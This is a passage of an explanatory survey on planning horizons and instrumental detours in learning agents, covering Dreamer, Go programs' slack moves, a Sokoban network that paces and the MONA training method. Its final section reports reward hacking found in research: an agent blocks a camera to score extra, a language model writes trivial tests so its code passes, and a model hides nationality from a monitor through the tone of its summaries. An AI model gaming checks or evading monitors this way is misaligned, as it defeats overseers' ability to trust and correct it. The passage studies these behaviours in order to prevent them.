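An agent with a short planning horizon can still complete long tasks. Dreamer, which Hafner and colleagues describe in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. This requires it to collect wood for a pickaxe, use that to mine stone for a better one, and then mine and smelt iron for a third. An episode can last 36,000 steps, but the sequences Dreamer simulates with its learned model are only 15 steps long.

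Dreamer uses these imagined sequences for training. It adds up the predicted rewards over the 15 steps, adds a learned value for the final state that estimates the rewards after that, and adjusts its policy towards actions that lead to high totals. During play it follows the policy without searching. Once Dreamer has sometimes found a diamond after making an iron pickaxe, its value estimate rises for states in which it has that pickaxe. An imagined sequence that ends with the pickaxe then scores well, which raises the value of having the iron to make it. Over many rounds of training, the value of the diamond spreads back to actions thousands of steps earlier.

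Minecraft is an imperfect example of instrumental subgoals because the researchers directly rewarded Dreamer for obtaining tools and, to a lesser extent, for staying healthy. Dreamer received 1 point the first time in each episode that it obtained each of 12 items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. It also gained 0.01 points for each heart of health it regained and lost 0.01 points for each heart it lost.

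These rewards probably mattered a lot. With Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997, a diamond 1,000 steps away is worth only about 5 per cent of its full value, so a single reward at the end would have given the agent little incentive to start collecting wood. Some of its behaviour was still purely instrumental. An iron pickaxe takes three ingots and a furnace takes eight pieces of cobblestone, but only the first ingot and the first piece of cobblestone earned a point, so Dreamer had to collect the rest for what it could make with them.

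Experiments with MuZero, which searches while it plays, show that the benefit of planning depends on the task. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's Go play kept improving even when it searched for about 100 times as long as in training. On Atari games, the improvement was smaller and levelled off at around 100 simulations. They suggested that this may have been because the learned model was less accurate for Atari. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick and colleagues (2021) studied the separate parts of MuZero's planning and found that it helped most during training, by producing better experience and better targets to learn from. Shallow search was enough except in the hardest reasoning tasks.

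A later paper, *What model does MuZero learn?* (He et al., 2023), offers an explanation. It found that MuZero's model was poor at evaluating policies that differed from those in its training, which limited how much further planning could improve its behaviour. The network's prior over actions reduced the damage by keeping the search close to familiar actions. This puts an agent that needs an unusual detour at a disadvantage, because the model is least reliable for a course of action the agent has never tried, and the prior makes the search less likely to consider it.

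### When the model is wrong about the detour

The tool example from the first section shows how a model error can make deeper search lead to worse decisions. Suppose 10 steps remain and the agent's model places the tool 3 steps away, but it is actually 6 steps away. A search through all 10 steps predicts 14 units from fetching the tool and 10 from working without it, so the agent fetches the tool and earns only 8. In a 5-step search with leaves valued at zero, the predicted benefit of the tool is too small to justify the trip, so the agent keeps working and earns 10.

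The shallow agent did better only by luck. If the model had been right about the tool, the same short search would have earned 10 units when 14 were available. A short horizon makes an agent miss useful detours as well as useless ones. The model can also overestimate the distance to the tool. If the tool is 3 steps away and the model places it 6 steps away, even an agent that searches to the end of the job predicts 8 units for the detour and rejects it.

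A learned leaf value can make up for a short search, as it does in Dreamer, but only for benefits the agent has learned about. If the agent has never gained anything from a tool, its value estimate gives it little reason to fetch that tool, and a 15-step search cannot reach a benefit that comes 100 steps later. An inflated estimate causes the opposite error, as in the first section.

This limits the test used for chess programs, in which a deeper search exposes a pointless sacrifice. A chess program's model of the game is exact, so searching deeper brings it closer to the truth. An agent with a learned model can search twice as deep and find the same false benefit, because both searches use the same wrong prediction. A better test is to carry out both the detour and direct pursuit in the real environment or an accurate simulator, as *HaM-World* did with its 64 action sequences, and compare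 the rewards they produce.

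## Go programs that give up points when they are winning

Go programs of the AlphaGo family often let the opponent take back territory once they are ahead, and win by a point or two when they could have won by ten. Human players call these "slack moves" and see them as mistakes, but the programs are trained only to win, and many of these moves do not lower their estimated chance of winning.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. At the end, each gets a point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White, who moves second, also gets a bonus called komi, usually 7.5 points. Whoever has more points wins, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty.

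DeepMind's AlphaGo, its successors and the open-source program Leela Zero learn only from whether they won or lost. They choose moves by MCTS, using a neural network to estimate the probability of winning at each leaf. The calculation ignores the size of the win. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues say this is why such programs choose inferior moves when they are ahead and often win narrowly.

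### A safe win or a big one

Suppose a program can choose between two moves. The safe move wins by 1 point 99 per cent of the time, and the ambitious move wins by 20 points 95 per cent of the time. If the program loses, it loses by 1 point with either move.

| Move | Probability of winning | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% | +0.98 |
| Ambitious | 95% | +18.95 |

A program that maximises its probability of winning plays the safe move. It gives up about 18 points on average to avoid four losses in every hundred games, which is the right choice because extra points don't count towards its objective. A program that maximises its average margin is equally right to play the ambitious move.

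More search may correct the estimates. If the ambitious move turns out to win 99.5 per cent of the time, the first program will switch to it. But if the original figures are accurate, it will play the safe move however long it searches. The preference for safety comes from the objective, and search affects only how well the program identifies which move is safe. The safe move directly serves the program's goal of winning, so it looks like a detour only to someone who thinks the goal is to score points.

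Designers have a good reason not to make a program maximise its average margin. A move that wins by 40 points 30 per cent of the time and otherwise loses by 5 has an average margin of 8.5 points, so the program would choose it over a certain win by half a point. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a post on a computer-Go mailing list, Sheppard (2019) recalls that older MCTS programs played better when they maximised wins, because an occasional huge win did not make up for many small losses.

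### Safety or indifference

In this example, the program gives up points to make the result more certain. It can also play slack moves that don't make a win any more certain, because it is indifferent to the margin. Late in a game, one move may be certain to win by 8.5 points and another by 0.5. Both have a value of 1, so in the MCTS selection formula from the first section, the network's prior guesses decide which move gets the most simulations, and the program plays that move. Training doesn't correct the choice, since both moves earn the same reward.

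Indifference can set in well before the win is certain. Morandin and colleagues model the probability of winning as

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βm))

Here *m* is the expected margin and β measures how settled the game is. With β = 1, a player whose lead shrinks from 1 point to 0 sees the probability fall from 73 to 50 per cent. If the lead shrinks from 10 points to 9, it falls by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and a tiny error in the network's estimate can hide the difference. In a follow-up also called *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) compare this to the "vanishing gradient" problem in training neural networks, where the learning signal becomes too weak to be useful.

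If the slack move wins more often than the best move that keeps the points, the program gave up the points for safety, and if both win equally often, it was indifferent. The program's own estimates are too imprecise for this comparison, which requires an exact solver or many games played from both positions. A more practical test is to reward the program for points as well as for winning. If it then wins by more without losing more games, giving up those extra points had not made it more likely to win.

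### What SAI gained by playing for points

SAI (Sensible Artificial Intelligence), a modified version of Leela Zero, makes this test possible. Its network estimates the expected margin and β separately, so the program can calculate its chance of winning under any points handicap. To train it, the researchers restarted some games from intermediate positions and changed the komi to make the chances even.

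SAI can then evaluate moves as if it had to give its opponent extra points. If it is 10 points ahead, giving the opponent 10 extra points makes the hypothetical game even. With β = 1, losing one more point would then lower its chance of winning from 50 to 27 per cent, so SAI rates a slack move clearly lower.

*SAI* (2020), the conference version of the follow-up, tested this on a 9×9 board with 1,000 simulations per move. It compared ordinary play with three settings that put increasing weight on points. The light setting averages the winning chance over a range of handicaps, up to the one that brings that chance halfway to 50 per cent. The medium setting extends the range until the chance reaches 50 per cent, and the heavy setting does the same but leaves out the smaller handicaps. Each setting applied only while SAI estimated that it was more likely to win than lose. The table shows the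 results when SAI played White, averaged over three networks. The margins count only games that SAI won.

| Weight on points | Wins against an equal network | Average margin | Wins against a weaker network | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| Light | 64.2% | 17.5 | 97.7% | 17.7 |
| Medium | 60.8% | 18.7 | 95.5% | 24.2 |
| Heavy | 52.5% | 22.4 | 90.7% | 36.2 |

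Against the weaker network, the light setting added about 10 points to the average win without losing any more games. SAI had been giving up those points in ordinary play because the size of a win did not affect its choice of moves. Playing for larger margins with the heavy setting lost 6.5 more games in every hundred. Against an equal opponent, even the light setting won five fewer games in every hundred, so playing for points involved real risk. When SAI played Black against an equal opponent, however, the light setting added 3.4 points to the average win without a significant loss of games.

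Both explanations are therefore right in some situations, and safety matters more against a strong opponent. The results are averages over whole games, so they do not show which individual moves had no effect on the chance of winning and which made the win safer.

A program that plays slack moves can still be strong. The researchers had Leela Zero and SAI's strongest network, on the medium setting, play the same weak opponent. They then gave two strong amateurs 20 wins by each program without saying which had played them. The amateurs found no inferior moves in 18 of SAI's games and 11 of Leela Zero's. By their count, SAI had won by 16.0 points on average and Leela Zero by 6.3. Yet when the two programs played each other, Leela Zero won 359 of 400 games. The sample of reviewed games is small and the networks differed in more than their objective, so the table is better evidence about the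 effect of rewarding points.

The winning probability is just as uninformative when a program is far behind, because every move seems to lose. When SAI gave the weakest network a two-stone head start, two of its three networks won less than 5 per cent of games in one condition. They won 12.0 and 22.5 per cent when, instead of maximising their estimated chance of winning, they evaluated positions as if they were less far behind. The third network did not benefit, and the effect was inconsistent at smaller disadvantages.

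### KataGo's reward for points

KataGo, a stronger open-source program, includes the margin directly in its objective. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, defines the value of a game that ends with margin *x* as

±1 + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/B)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. *B* is the width of the board, and x₀ is the margin the network predicts at the start of each search. The weight *c* was 0.5 early in training and later fell to 0.3. The arctan curve is steepest near the predicted margin and flattens on both sides, so KataGo gains by keeping points that are easily within reach but gains little by gambling on a huge win.

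On a full 19×19 board with *c* = 0.5, one extra point near the expected margin is worth about as much as 0.8 percentage points of winning probability. Suppose KataGo faced the two moves in the first example and expected a margin of 10. The safe move would be worth 0.84 and the ambitious one 1.04, so it would play for the 20-point win and accept four more losses per hundred games. It would choose the safe move only if *c* were below about 0.14. At the weights Wu used in training, this kind of reward, which Sheppard calls a tie-breaker, can outweigh a difference in safety.

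Wu added the reward partly because a program without it may give up territory that it could easily defend. In his tests, removing the reward slowed learning, at least up to strong amateur level. It also spread the search's simulations more evenly over the available moves, as one would expect if the program rated winning moves more similarly.

Points can also help a program win, because a 10-point lead can survive a later mistake that would erase a half-point lead. Keeping a comfortable lead is a useful instrumental subgoal for a program that may have misjudged the position, but the program has no reason to keep its lead if it already evaluates the game as won. Sheppard writes that a program that considers only wins and losses is "content to bleed points", and that it sometimes loses unnecessarily as a result.

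### KataGo against perfect play

*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compared KataGo with an exact solver on endgame puzzles. The solver divides the board into independent local fights and works out the best play in each. In the original puzzles, White moves first and wins by exactly half a point with perfect play. Giving up even one point would lose White the game, so mistakes that lose these puzzles can't be due to indifference to the winning margin.

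KataGo did make such mistakes. With its strong network and 100 simulations, it found a correct move in about 74 per cent of the 22 original puzzles. When it used 500 simulations per move and played against the solver from positions that arise when both sides play a puzzle perfectly, it kept the win in 90.8 per cent of games. In one puzzle it rated every move as more likely to lose than win, although one move won. Husna and Müller attribute some of the errors to the network, which misjudges the relative values of similar moves and often prefers a simple capture that is worth slightly less.

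They also checked how often KataGo chose the move with the largest local gain. Other moves can be just as good for the final result, so the table counts the two separately. The table covers 125 positions from perfectly played puzzles and 345 from simplified versions of another puzzle.

| Network and positions | Best result kept, no search | Best result kept, 100 simulations | Largest gain chosen, no search | Largest gain chosen, 100 simulations |
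|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, perfectly played | 92.6% | 97.6% | 82.4% | 85.0% |
| Strong, simplified | 100% | 100% | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Weak, perfectly played | 77.8% | 85.0% | 56.6% | 71.4% |
| Weak, simplified | 95.3% | 96.8% | 55.1% | 68.1% |

In the simplified positions, the strong network always kept the best result but chose the largest gain less than three quarters of the time, and search barely changed this. Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo concentrates on finding any win, which would fit the indifference explanation. But a smaller gain that keeps the best possible result gives up no points against perfect play, so choosing it is not a slack move. With the weak network, search made KataGo choose the largest gain much more often.

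### Whether more simulations would help

None of these experiments varied the number of simulations while counting the points a winning program gave away. The two explanations predict different effects of more search. Go involves no chance, so with perfect play every position is already won, lost or drawn, and a win probability such as 95 per cent reflects uncertainty about how the players will continue. As search removes that uncertainty, giving up points adds less safety, but the program comes to rate all winning moves equally. More search should therefore reduce the number of points given up for safety without eliminating the losses that occur because winning moves are rated equally.

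The little available evidence fits this. In matches against a Japanese professional and a top Korean amateur, SAI used 50,000 simulations per move and gave no weight to points. The researchers suspected that it still began to play slack moves once it was ahead, after move 27 in one game and from move 20 in another. They based this suspicion on SAI's own evaluations and did not replay the games with fewer simulations.

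Husna and Müller varied the amount of search from 100 to 102,400 simulations, but they counted errors in the puzzles. With the strong network, performance improved and then declined as the number of simulations grew, as in the MCTS pathology described in the previous section. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 simulations but later switched to a losing one. A program that searches longer can therefore still misjudge which moves are safe, even when its objective favors safe moves.

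## A Sokoban network that moves in circles to gain thinking time

Designers wrote the search procedure for the chess and Go programs in the earlier sections and decided how long it would run. A neural network can also learn to plan without a built-in search, and it may then learn ways to get more computation before it commits to a move. One such network, which plays the puzzle game Sokoban, sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box. This lowers its reward and changes nothing on the board, but it gives the network time to improve its plan.

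### The game and the network

A Sokoban player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single bad move can make a level unsolvable.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which learned to solve Sokoban puzzles from rewards alone, without being given the rules of the game or a search procedure. Before each move, it runs the same stack of layers several times. Its internal state carries over to the next move, so it can continue an earlier calculation. When Guez and colleagues made trained networks stand still for a few steps at the start of a level, the networks kept computing and solved about 5 per cent more medium-difficulty levels.

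In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own version, which runs three layers three times per move. Each level has four boxes. The network gains 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and it loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every move. Its discount factor is 0.97, which gives an effective horizon of about 33 steps.

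They also tried "thinking steps", in which the network computes but does not move. With six of these at the start, it solved 6.9 per cent of levels that it had failed without them, and failed 2.2 per cent that it had solved. In the newly solved levels, it put the first box on a target about four steps later. Without the thinking steps, it had taken an early reward that spoiled the rest of the level, much as Berliner's chess programs took a gain too soon.

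### A plan that causes the moves

Taufeeque and colleagues used linear probes to look for a plan inside the network. These probes are simple formulas for predicting a particular fact from a network's internal values. For each square, their main probe predicts whether the player will push a box off it, and in which direction. It correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

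Accurate prediction doesn't prove that the network uses this information, since the values might only correlate with whatever determines its moves. To test this, the researchers made the smallest change to the internal state that would change the direction the probe predicted, and checked whether the network's move changed too. In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that such edits could produce an alternative move in 82.5 per cent of positions.

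Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found the same with a separately trained DRC network. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the network's state to mark the short route as unused and steer the network towards the long one. With edits to the last layer, the network walked the long way in 98.8 per cent of levels, compared with 27.8 per cent for random edits of similar size. When the choice was between two routes for a box, it pushed the box the long way in 80.6 per cent of levels, compared with 4.1 per cent for random edits.

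The network also keeps revising its plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues imposed a poor plan and then stopped editing, the network usually replaced it with a better one.

### Building a path from both ends

The 2025 follow-up explains how the network forms these plans. Its internal state consists of 96 maps of the board, called channels, and 59 of them store parts of paths. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that the network will push a box right from there. The network builds a path as follows:

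1. Start. It raises the values on squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Extend. Small filters lengthen each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Filters that continue straight ahead are stronger than those that turn, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go on.
3. Prune. Walls produce negative values. The same filters carry these back along a blocked path and weaken it, which lets another branch grow.
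4. Choose. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the pruning step on a level where the path first runs into a wall. When they forced the negative values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of channels and filters.

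This method takes time because each filter covers only a three-by-three area of squares, so each application can extend a path by only one square. On a large test level, paths had grown 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target after four moves. The network's plan is therefore least complete at the start of a level, when a wrong push can do the most damage.

### Where the circles occur

A circle, or cycle, is a series of moves that returns the player to the same place without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five moves.

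Moving in circles makes success worth much less. For a level the network can finish in 30 moves, a four-move circle at the start lowers the discounted value of success from 2.14 to 1.51, counting only the move penalties and the 10 points for finishing. Failure, with a penalty for every move up to the limit of 120, is worth −3.25. The circle is therefore worthwhile only if it multiplies the chance of success by more than about 1.13, for example by raising it from 70 per cent to above 79. If the chance is already above 88 per cent, the circle can't be worthwhile. About three quarters of the lost value comes from delaying the final reward, and the rest from the penalties for the extra moves.

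Circling on every level would therefore waste reward, but it could make sense when the plan is unusually poor. The researchers compared circles on hard levels with moves made equally early in other games. They measured the plan's accuracy by its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted pushes that are right with the share of actual pushes that the plan includes.

| | Circles | Comparable moves outside circles |
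|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the plan at the start | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Gain in accuracy per move | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per move | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The network circles when its plan is worse than usual, and the plan then improves faster. But a poor plan has more room to improve, so the faster improvement may not be due to the circling. The difference is also small. At these rates, a four-move circle adds about 4 points of accuracy, compared with 2.4 for four other moves. Part of the benefit of circling may be that the network pushes no boxes while its plan is unreliable.

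### Replacing circles with free computation

If the network circles to gain computation, it should stop when it can do that computation without moving. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a level where the player wanders back and forth before pushing anything, as if "buying time". When the network is given thinking steps before its first move, the player takes a more direct route and finishes sooner. Across the medium levels, six thinking steps removed about 75 per cent of the circles that began in the first five moves.

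They also replaced individual circles with thinking time, giving the network *N* thinking steps just before it would have started a circle of *N* moves. In 82.4 per cent of cases, it made no circle during the next *N* moves. In at least 60 per cent of levels, its next 30 or more moves were the same as those it had made after the original circle.

These results fit the idea that circles provide thinking time, but they would also fit if the network set off with an unfinished plan, found a better one on the way and turned back. In one specially built level with two equally good routes, it went three squares to the right, returned to the start and went left. Extra computation at the start would also prevent this kind of circle, even if the network was not circling to gain time.

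A retraining experiment separates the two explanations better. The original network had to move at every step, so the researchers trained new versions that could also stand still, with a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 for doing so. The smaller the penalty, the more often the networks stood still, while the total number of steps spent circling or standing still stayed roughly the same or fell slightly. A network that circles only because it changes its plan would have little reason to stand still. Training therefore favoured delay despite the penalty, and partly replaced circling with standing still, which was penalised less. Some circles remained, and Taufeeque and colleagues think that a small fraction are accidental.

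The researchers left out circles made after the network had placed its last box. Circling can be useful at the start of a level, but the network also circles until time runs out when a level has become unsolvable and more planning cannot help.

Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the network with one that has no memory, which almost never circles. They take this as a sign that training can remove circling when it doesn't help. The comparison is weak because a network without memory receives the same input when it returns to a position and is likely to repeat its moves. Circling could trap it until the end of the level, so the training incentive against circling was much stronger.

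### A detour that more computation removes

Moving in circles is a very small example of cognitive enhancement, which Bostrom lists among the things that many agents would find useful. The network gives up immediate progress to get more computation, which it uses to solve the puzzle. This detour is useful only because the network plans slowly, whereas the tool in the first section is useful even to a perfect planner.

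Pacing is therefore an exception to the test used for chess programs. A piece sacrifice that disappears when the program searches deeper was probably a mistake. Pacing also disappears when the network gets more computation, but it may have been the right choice when the network had too little. A fairer test would block the circles without giving the network extra computation. If the network then solved fewer levels, that would show the circles had been useful.

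In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) explain mathematically why such behaviour might appear and then fade. They define a thought action as one that changes the agent's internal state but neither earns reward nor affects the world. They prove that an optimal policy never takes one, because it could choose the right action immediately and get its reward sooner. However, a policy that is still learning can benefit from thought actions.

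In one example, an agent stands on a line of ten squares with a goal at one end. In one internal state it walks away from the goal, and in the other towards it. After one round of improvement, the agent switches to the better state before walking. After four rounds, it goes directly to the goal when close but still switches first when far away. After ten rounds, it never switches.

The Sokoban network partly follows this pattern. Most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. Over the rest of the two billion training steps, the benefit slowly declined on medium levels, perhaps because the network had learned better shortcuts for them, but it did not decline on hard levels. A network of fixed size can't store the best first move for every possible puzzle, so extra thinking time may never become useless. One puzzle larger than those used in training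 required 128 thinking steps. More planning capacity may stop the network from pacing on a given set of puzzles, but it could pace again on harder ones.

### A habit or a subgoal

Whether pacing counts as a subgoal depends on how much "subgoal" implies about the network. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends their growth. Intended outcomes in this sense include instrumental goals, such as a coffee-making robot's goal of getting beans.

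Giving the network extra thinking steps without making it move is close to this test. The network mostly passes, since it usually stops circling when it gets those steps. A simple reflex to keep moving until the plan is complete would also pass, however. Ward and colleagues show that behaviour reveals an agent's intentions if the agent adapts optimally when its circumstances change, but the Sokoban network often plays suboptimally.

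Evidence from inside the network suggests that circling is a habit. A probe trained to detect whether the network was in a circle reached an F1 score of only 31 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for always answering yes. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network does not represent whether it is circling. Its stored plans don't seem to account for time either. In the follow-up, the researchers started the network with two partly built paths, each two squares from completion, and it chose the 13-square path over the 7-square one. It normally prefers short paths because they join up first. The network is therefore unlikely to decide to circle by weighing the extra moves against the value of a better plan.

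Pacing is still an instrumental subgoal in the broad sense used so far, because training preserved it for helping to solve levels and didn't reward it directly. But the network probably doesn't work out that more computation would be useful and then look for ways to get it. An agent that did could find a new source of computation when one became available, whereas the Sokoban networks learned to stand still only through further training in which they could practise it.

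## Training with a one-step horizon: the MONA experiments

The Sokoban network learned to walk in circles because its training gave early moves credit for rewards that came many moves later. Reinforcement learning normally works this way, and it is how agents learn useful preparatory steps. The same process also reinforces early actions that let an agent collect reward later in a way its designers never intended.

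*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to prevent this. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, shortens the training horizon, which is how many steps of later reward count when training reinforces an action. The training horizon affects what an agent learns to do, but unlike search depth, it does not limit how much the trained agent calculates before acting. A language model trained with a horizon of one step can still write out a long plan within that step.

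### What each action gets credit for

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action aᵢ in state sᵢ that maximises the expected value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

MONA drops all the later rewards and maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is approval, an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's ratings or another AI system, but it must judge the action without seeing its eventual results.

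Suppose an action carries a penalty of 0.01 and makes it possible to collect an unintended reward of 1 several steps later. Ordinary training without discounting credits the action with about 0.99, minus the penalties for the steps in between. MONA credits it with −0.01 plus the overseer's approval. An overseer who sees no point in the action will approve of it less than of one that visibly advances the task, so training favours the latter. The overseer doesn't need to know that the action could lead to the unintended reward. The agent may still collect that reward by chance while exploring, but only the last action gets credit for it.

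Farquhar and colleagues also prove this in terms of incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect its objective through that thing. Under ordinary training, the objective for each action includes all later rewards, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the immediate result, the immediate reward, and the overseer's approval, so it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

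### A camera that ends the game

The longest tasks in the study take place in a gridworld of 4 by 4 cells with two boxes, a hole in one corner and a camera pointed at the hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects this. But the agent earns 1 point for every box in the hole and loses 0.01 for every step, up to a limit of 50 steps. It can earn more by blocking the camera's view with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

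Blocking the camera is a detour in the sense used so far, because it delays the first delivery to make a second one possible. It is also a sound plan for the reward the agent receives, so the fault is in the reward. Berliner's chess programs stopped sacrificing pieces when they searched far enough, but a longer training horizon gives an agent in this gridworld more reason to block the camera.

A made-up starting position shows why. Suppose the agent needs 6 steps to deliver one box directly. If it blocks the camera first, it delivers one box after 11 steps and the other after 16. The agent gets no approval reward, and training counts only the rewards within its horizon.

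| Training horizon | Total for direct delivery | Total for blocking the camera first | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | −0.05 | −0.05 | nothing useful |
| 10 steps | 0.94 | −0.10 | to deliver one box |
| 16 steps | 0.94 | 1.84 | to block the camera |

Farquhar and colleagues found the same three outcomes when they varied the horizon from 1 step to the full 50. They computed each agent's policy by value iteration, with one round for each step of the horizon. To set the approval, they computed the best policy under the reward they actually wanted, which gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for any further box. The approval for an action was the value of the next state under that policy.

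With this perfect approval, the one-step agent delivered a single box as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera from more starting positions. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, agents with short horizons often failed at the task, and the agent needed a longer horizon to succeed reliably. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well at some intermediate horizon without blocking the camera. Without approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to succeed, but it avoided blocking better than with very noisy approval.

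The longest safe horizon depended on how hard the camera was to block. In another version, the grid held four partly transparent boxes, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the view. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before blocking appeared. This helps designers only if they know how long the unintended strategy takes, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that in practice they won't.

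They repeated the comparison with small neural networks trained by PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from the data they had released:

| Behaviour after training | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Blocks the camera and delivers both | 91.5% | 0.0% |
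| Fails | 0.7% | 0.1% |

These figures confirm what the original runs showed, but they don't come from new training runs.

Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a network that always blocked the camera, to test whether MONA avoided blocking only because the approval steered the agent away from trying it. The network stopped blocking and delivered one box instead, after about as many training steps as a new network needed to learn the task. The one-step horizon therefore changed what training reinforced as well as what the agent explored.

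The gridworld is less informative about overseers because its approval came from a policy that already encoded the intended solution, which real overseers often won't know. The results without approval show that a short horizon can prevent blocking by itself, but that the agent may then accomplish little.

### Two-step tasks for a language model

The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, on tasks with only two steps. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, but only ordinary training used the second step's reward to reinforce the first step as well.

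In the programming task, the model first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of Gemini scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the difficult cases. The reward for the code depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed. Easy tests therefore earned nothing extra in the first step but made the second step easier. The researchers trained on 649 problems, evaluated on 500, and ran each method ten times.

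After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing trivial tests, often repeating the same one ten times, along with code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model also tried easy tests during training but did not adopt them as a strategy. The researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training would have something to improve, so it is hard to infer how large the gains would be in ordinary use.

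In the other task, the model summarised an artificial loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

The ordinarily trained model made nearly perfect decisions while almost never triggering the monitor. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, so it must have been passing on nationality indirectly. It did so mainly through the tone of the summary. The MONA model got about 70 per cent right, the best possible result without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its accuracy.

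The experiment is better evidence that later reward can shape an earlier step than that monitoring teaches a model to hide information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, yet the model still passed the information on indirectly. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce agents that took turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but settled on normal competitive bidding, as they did under MONA, so the experiment showed no difference between the methods. Training over a longer horizon makes strategies like taking turns profitable, but an agent may still fail to learn them.

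### Which detours survive

A one-step horizon removes both useful and harmful detours, and approval restores only those that the overseer recognises as useful. In the first section's tool example, an agent trained on immediate reward alone would never fetch the tool. If the approval equals the true value of everything that follows an action, it does in training what an exact leaf evaluation does in search. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA then finds an optimal policy. They also prove that if the approval reflects how well an expert would do from the next state, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

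An overseer who doesn't know what the tool is for will not approve of fetching it, however useful it is. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They think MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because nobody could have approved of it beforehand. MONA also does not maximise total reward, so it will generally score lower than ordinary training on that measure. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' unintended strategies.

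In general, the more approval depends on actual outcomes, the closer MONA comes to ordinary training. To give the overseer more foresight in the loan task, the researchers passed each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let that copy make the decision, and used the result as approval. The trained model soon learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy would decide according to nationality. The horizon was still one step, but the approval now included the later reward.

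Real overseers will be imperfect in other ways. Heath replaced the perfect approval in the gridworld with approval from two simple classifiers, one trained to predict intended behaviour and the other to predict camera blocking. The best run had no blocking, but the agent delivered one box as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that has barely learned to push a box into the hole has little opportunity to misuse the camera, so the absence of blocking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

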